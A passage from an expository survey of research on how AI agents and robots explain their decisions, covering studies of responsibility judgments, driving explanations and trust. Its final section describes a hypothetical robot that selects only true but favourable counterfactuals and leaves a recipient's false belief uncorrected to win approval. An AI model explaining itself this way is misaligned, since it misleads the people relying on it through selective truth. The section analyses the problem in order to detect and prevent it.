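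In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg extended this approach to agents with intentions. Participants watched a red agent try to reach a star before time ran out. A blue agent, the only one able to move boxes, tried to help or hinder it. Separate groups rated what blue intended, how likely red would have been to succeed without blue, and how responsible blue was for the outcome.

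Participants could judge intentions from actions. A program that computed which goal would make blue's moves sensible predicted their ratings of intention with a correlation of 0.93. Their judgments of responsibility depended on more than intention. In two clips, they rated blue's intention to help about equally, but held blue more responsible for red's success in the clip where red could not have succeeded alone.

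The table gives the correlation between people's responsibility ratings and predictions from different kinds of information. In the second experiment, the agents also reasoned about each other's intentions, so blue could deceive red. In one clip, blue picked up a box as if to clear the way but then left it there, forcing red to turn back.

| Information used to predict responsibility | Simple agents | Agents that reason about each other |
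|---|---|---|
| Intention | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual (would red have succeeded without blue?) | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Visible features, such as the number of steps | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Intention and the counterfactual together gave the best prediction of the average rating each time, but in the second experiment the combination best described only 14 of the 50 participants. The ratings of the other 36 were better described by intention alone or the counterfactual alone. An explanation that gives only one part will leave out what some listeners care about most, so a robot that has moved a trolley for a nurse should give both: "I moved it so that you could get past. Otherwise you would have had to go round by the lift."

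A third experiment tested how people judge red, the agent that blue helps or hinders. Some participants saw only one round, in which red failed. Others had first seen a round that showed whether blue was a helper or a hinderer. This second group held red more responsible for failing (72.7 versus 44.0 on a 100-point scale) and blue somewhat less responsible. They seem to have considered what would have happened if red had learned from the first round. If this also holds for announcements, a robot that warns a recipient about likely delays shifts some of the responsibility for those delays onto the recipient.

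### The agent or its circumstances

When the robot is late, people may also want to know whether to blame its decision rule or the building. Brockbank, Yang and colleagues put a similar question to 150 people in *Without his cookies, he's just a monster*. Two farmers gathered berries on a grid and could take about ten steps. Some trees had an unknown number of berries, and the optimistic farmer expected eight on each of these while the pessimistic farmer expected two. Participants watched a farmer start from one of two corners and succeed or fail. They then judged how much the farmer's outlook or the starting corner had mattered.

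Ratings of causes again correlated with ratings of counterfactuals from separate groups (0.79 for the corner and 0.61 for the farmer's outlook). A program that simulated the alternatives predicted people's counterfactual judgments about the corner well (0.82), but for the farmer's outlook the correlation was only 0.37 and not statistically significant. Participants agreed closely with each other in their ratings, so they were not guessing. People's idea of what a robot with a different decision rule would have done may therefore differ from what an engineer would find by running that rule.

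The study also gives mixed evidence on whether people simulate at all. Simple cues, such as how many berries lay near the starting corner, predicted the causal ratings better overall than counterfactual judgments did. But counterfactual judgments predicted the ratings better for 20 of the 30 people who rated the farmer's outlook and 22 of the 30 who rated the corner.

### What people want to hear about a self-driving car

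That people imagine alternatives when they judge causes does not mean that they want to hear about those alternatives. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, had 54 people watch short animations of traffic and explain what a blue car did. Besides a plain description, participants wrote three kinds of explanation:

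- *goal-based*: why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal;
- *mechanistic*: how the scene influenced the car;
- *counterfactual*: what changes to the scene would have made the car act differently.

Another 382 people rated 986 of these explanations. They rated the goal-based and mechanistic ones slightly higher than the counterfactual ones, even after the researchers allowed for length. The best predictor of a high rating was how much an explanation seemed to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions. This was true whichever kind of explanation the writer had been asked for, and whether the writer believed a person or a computer was driving. Even among the plain descriptions, 38% contained words of purpose, such as "waited to let them cross".

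The differences between the three kinds of explanation were small compared with the differences within each kind. For a car that stopped at a crossing, one goal-based explanation scored 4.8 out of 5 and another, "It just followed the directions", scored 2.06. A counterfactual explanation of the same stop scored 4.33.

The result also concerns only one form of counterfactual, which describes the car's policy, as in "If there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped." The counterfactual prompt required this form. A counterfactual can also describe the world and imply the car's purpose, as in "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit them." The goal-based prompt required writers to compare the car's actions with alternatives, so the preference for goals is compatible with a preference for contrastive explanations.

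Gyevnar and colleagues also discuss earlier studies with the opposite result. In one, Celar and Byrne showed people decisions by a program that judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. Participants were more satisfied with "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" than with a statement that 5 units had put the person over it. That program applies a simple rule, so people can learn a good deal about its threshold from one counterfactual. A car's decisions in traffic don't depend on a single threshold, and people tend to think of the car as an agent with aims.

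These ratings measure what people like. Some explanations scored close to the maximum even though their writers had only watched animations and had no access to a planner's reasons. An explanation can evidently satisfy people without coming from the system that made the decision.

### What explanations changed

Three user studies tested explanations from methods described earlier. The table gives their designs.

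| Study | People analysed | What the researchers compared | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues, StarCraft II | 120 in four groups | Short causal explanations, detailed causal explanations, lists of relevant variables, no explanation | Prediction of the agent's next action, satisfaction, trust |
| Gyevnar and colleagues, CEMA | 200 | CEMA's explanations of a self-driving car and the best-rated ones by people; trust before and after reading | Ratings of quality, trust |
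| Winikoff, belief-desire-intention agents | 104 in three groups | Contrastive explanations, full explanations, no explanation | Preference, quality, trust, belief that the system had acted correctly |

Only the StarCraft study tested what people had learned. Participants watched five clips of the game and could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. They then saw eight new clips and predicted the agent's next move, with "I don't know" counted as wrong. Participants who had received short causal explanations were right 68% of the time, compared with 53% for those who had received none. Those who had received lists of relevant variables were right 56% of the time, so having something to read was not enough to produce the same improvement.

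The short causal explanations improved people's predictions but did not significantly raise their trust or their ratings of how well they understood. A questionnaire about understanding would have missed the main benefit. Madumal and colleagues suggest that building trust may take more interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player.

Participants rated CEMA's explanations alongside the 25 best-rated explanations that people had written for each driving scenario. They rated CEMA's 0.22 points higher on a five-point scale when the researchers did not label them as CEMA's, but the difference was not significant when the researchers did. Participants who filled in the trust questionnaire after reading explanations gave ratings 0.11 points higher than those who filled it in beforehand. They had read a mixture of CEMA's explanations and people's, so this comparison does not show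 which kind raised trust. The car also had a good reason for its manoeuvre in all four scenarios, so the study could not show whether trust would have fallen if the reason had been bad.

Winikoff showed participants six decisions by a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. He excluded 57 of 161 responses, mostly because participants failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with median ratings of 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 to 3.2 for full explanations. But the ratings were 3.33 and 3.5 among people who received no explanation, and neither kind of explanation differed significantly from no explanation.

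Participants favoured the contrastive explanation for two decisions and the full one for two others, and had no clear preference for the remaining two. For the two decisions where they favoured the full explanation, people who had received it were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had received no explanation. People's preferences between two explanations shown side by side are therefore a poor guide to how either one will affect their confidence.

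One contrastive explanation probably failed because it used the wrong foil, the alternative against which an action is compared. It compared using a spatula to flip a pancake with tossing the pancake in the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff recommends having the user name the foil. He also suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce trust, though his experiment did not vary length separately from content.

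The other studies he cites had mixed results. Amitai and colleagues, working with agents that solve Markov decision processes, also found that the explanations people prefer are not always the most effective. Kaptein and colleagues found that explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations. Omeiza and colleagues found that contrastive explanations of driving helped people decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss, but did not significantly improve understanding.

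### Designing a test that can expose a bad explanation

More trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. None of the three user studies measured whether explanations helped people notice a wrong decision. An engineer who wants to measure this has to include some wrong decisions in the study.

Suppose the chance that the corridor is blocked has risen to 50% on some days, but the robot still uses its old estimate of 30%. On those days the corridor takes 7 minutes on average and the off-peak lift takes 6, so the robot is wrong to choose the corridor. Participants know how often they have seen the corridor blocked. They judge ten right decisions and ten wrong ones, with either no explanation, "The corridor is faster", or "The corridor is blocked 30% of the time, so it is faster". The results below are invented.

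| Explanation | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Correct judgments out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| "The corridor is faster" | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| "The corridor is blocked 30% of the time, so it is faster" | 8 | 2 | 16 |

The shorter explanation raises acceptance from 12 decisions to 17 but makes people's judgments slightly worse. The longer one lowers acceptance to 10 and makes their judgments much better, because it includes a figure they can compare with what they have seen. If the engineer had tested only correct decisions, the shorter explanation would have scored best.

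The cases that participants are asked to predict must be chosen equally carefully. The robot that is barred from the lift says it takes the corridor because the corridor is faster. To test this explanation, the engineer should include a day when the lift is faster, because only then will participants who believed the robot wrongly predict that it will take the lift.

A full test could run as follows.

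1. Ask participants what they expected the robot to do, so that the explanation can address the right foil.
2. Assign them at random to the new explanation, the existing one or none.
3. Have them predict the robot's actions in changed circumstances that someone other than the explanation's designer has chosen.
4. Show them right and wrong decisions in random order and ask which they would accept.
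5. Ask about satisfaction and trust last, and compare the answers with the earlier results.

The groups also have to be large enough to show whether an explanation helps. In the StarCraft study, which had 30 people per group, those given detailed causal explanations scored 1.7 points higher out of 16 on the prediction task than those given no explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 3.5. The detailed explanations may therefore have been useless or may have helped more than the short ones seemed to.

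To test whether the counterfactual itself helps, a study should give two groups explanations that differ only in whether they include it. One group might read "I took the corridor to arrive sooner", and the other might read the same sentence followed by "I would take the lift if the corridor were blocked more than one time in three". Longer explanations generally got higher ratings in the driving study, so a third group should read the first sentence followed by one about as long as the counterfactual but without a counterfactual in it.

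### When true statements mislead

An agent that can predict how a listener will react can use that prediction to choose what to tell her. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation*, Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) built a program that predicts how competent a guide robot will seem to the person following it. When the predicted competence is low, the program searches for the smallest change in movement that should make the robot seem competent.

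In a test with 40 people, the new movements raised ratings of competence from 1.96 to 3.59 out of 5. The program mostly replaced hesitation and turning away with direct movement towards the goal, which often works better as well as looking better. But it did not account for walls, and in one of the 20 scenes tested in the study it sent the robot towards a wall instead of around it. A search similar to the one Diehl and colleagues used for movements could also select sentences.

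A robot's explanations could be one-sided even if every statement in them is true. Suppose the robot made ten off-peak trips this week, all by corridor. Seven took 4 minutes, and three took 10 because the corridor was blocked. The lift would have taken 6 minutes each time. The robot can truthfully give seven counterfactuals such as "on Monday morning the lift would have taken 2 minutes longer". If it has learned that people approve of such statements, it may never mention that the lift would have been 4 minutes quicker on the other three trips.

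A recipient who hears only the favourable cases will conclude that the corridor saves 2 minutes per trip. But the ten trips took 58 minutes in total and would have taken 60 by lift, so the average saving was 12 seconds. If she has a parcel that must arrive within 8 minutes, this error will lead her to accept the corridor, which misses the deadline three times in ten, even though the off-peak lift would always meet it.

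Checking each statement against a causal model would not catch this, because each statement is correct and the fault is in which trips the robot selects. An engineer can remove much of the robot's freedom to choose by fixing a rule in advance, such as reporting the latest trip, a random trip or the average of all trips. The recipient should also be able to choose a trip herself, for example by asking about Thursday, when her parcel was late.

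The agent still needs a model of the recipient to leave out what she already knows. The engineer could let the explanation program use estimates of what she believes but not of what she would approve of. Even then, the agent could gain acceptance by leaving a false belief uncorrected. Suppose she thinks the lift takes 9 minutes off-peak. The corridor already looks best to her, so the smallest explanation in model reconciliation would correct nothing, even though her mistake about the lift is the one that matters for her urgent parcel.

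The choice of reward also affects what the program mentions. Training it on satisfaction or trust favours explanations that pick out the seven favourable trips. If the reward is instead how well people predict the robot, training favours mentioning the blockages, provided that the test cases include blocked corridors and the program does not choose the cases.

Engineers can also test for misleading selection directly. They give one group the explanation the agent selected and another group the record of all ten trips, then ask both how to send the urgent parcel. If the first group chooses the corridor and the second the lift, the explanation has led people to a choice they would not have made with the full record. Reading full records takes too long for everyday use, but engineers could run this comparison on a sample of the agent's explanations and repeat it whenever they retrain the program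 that selects them.
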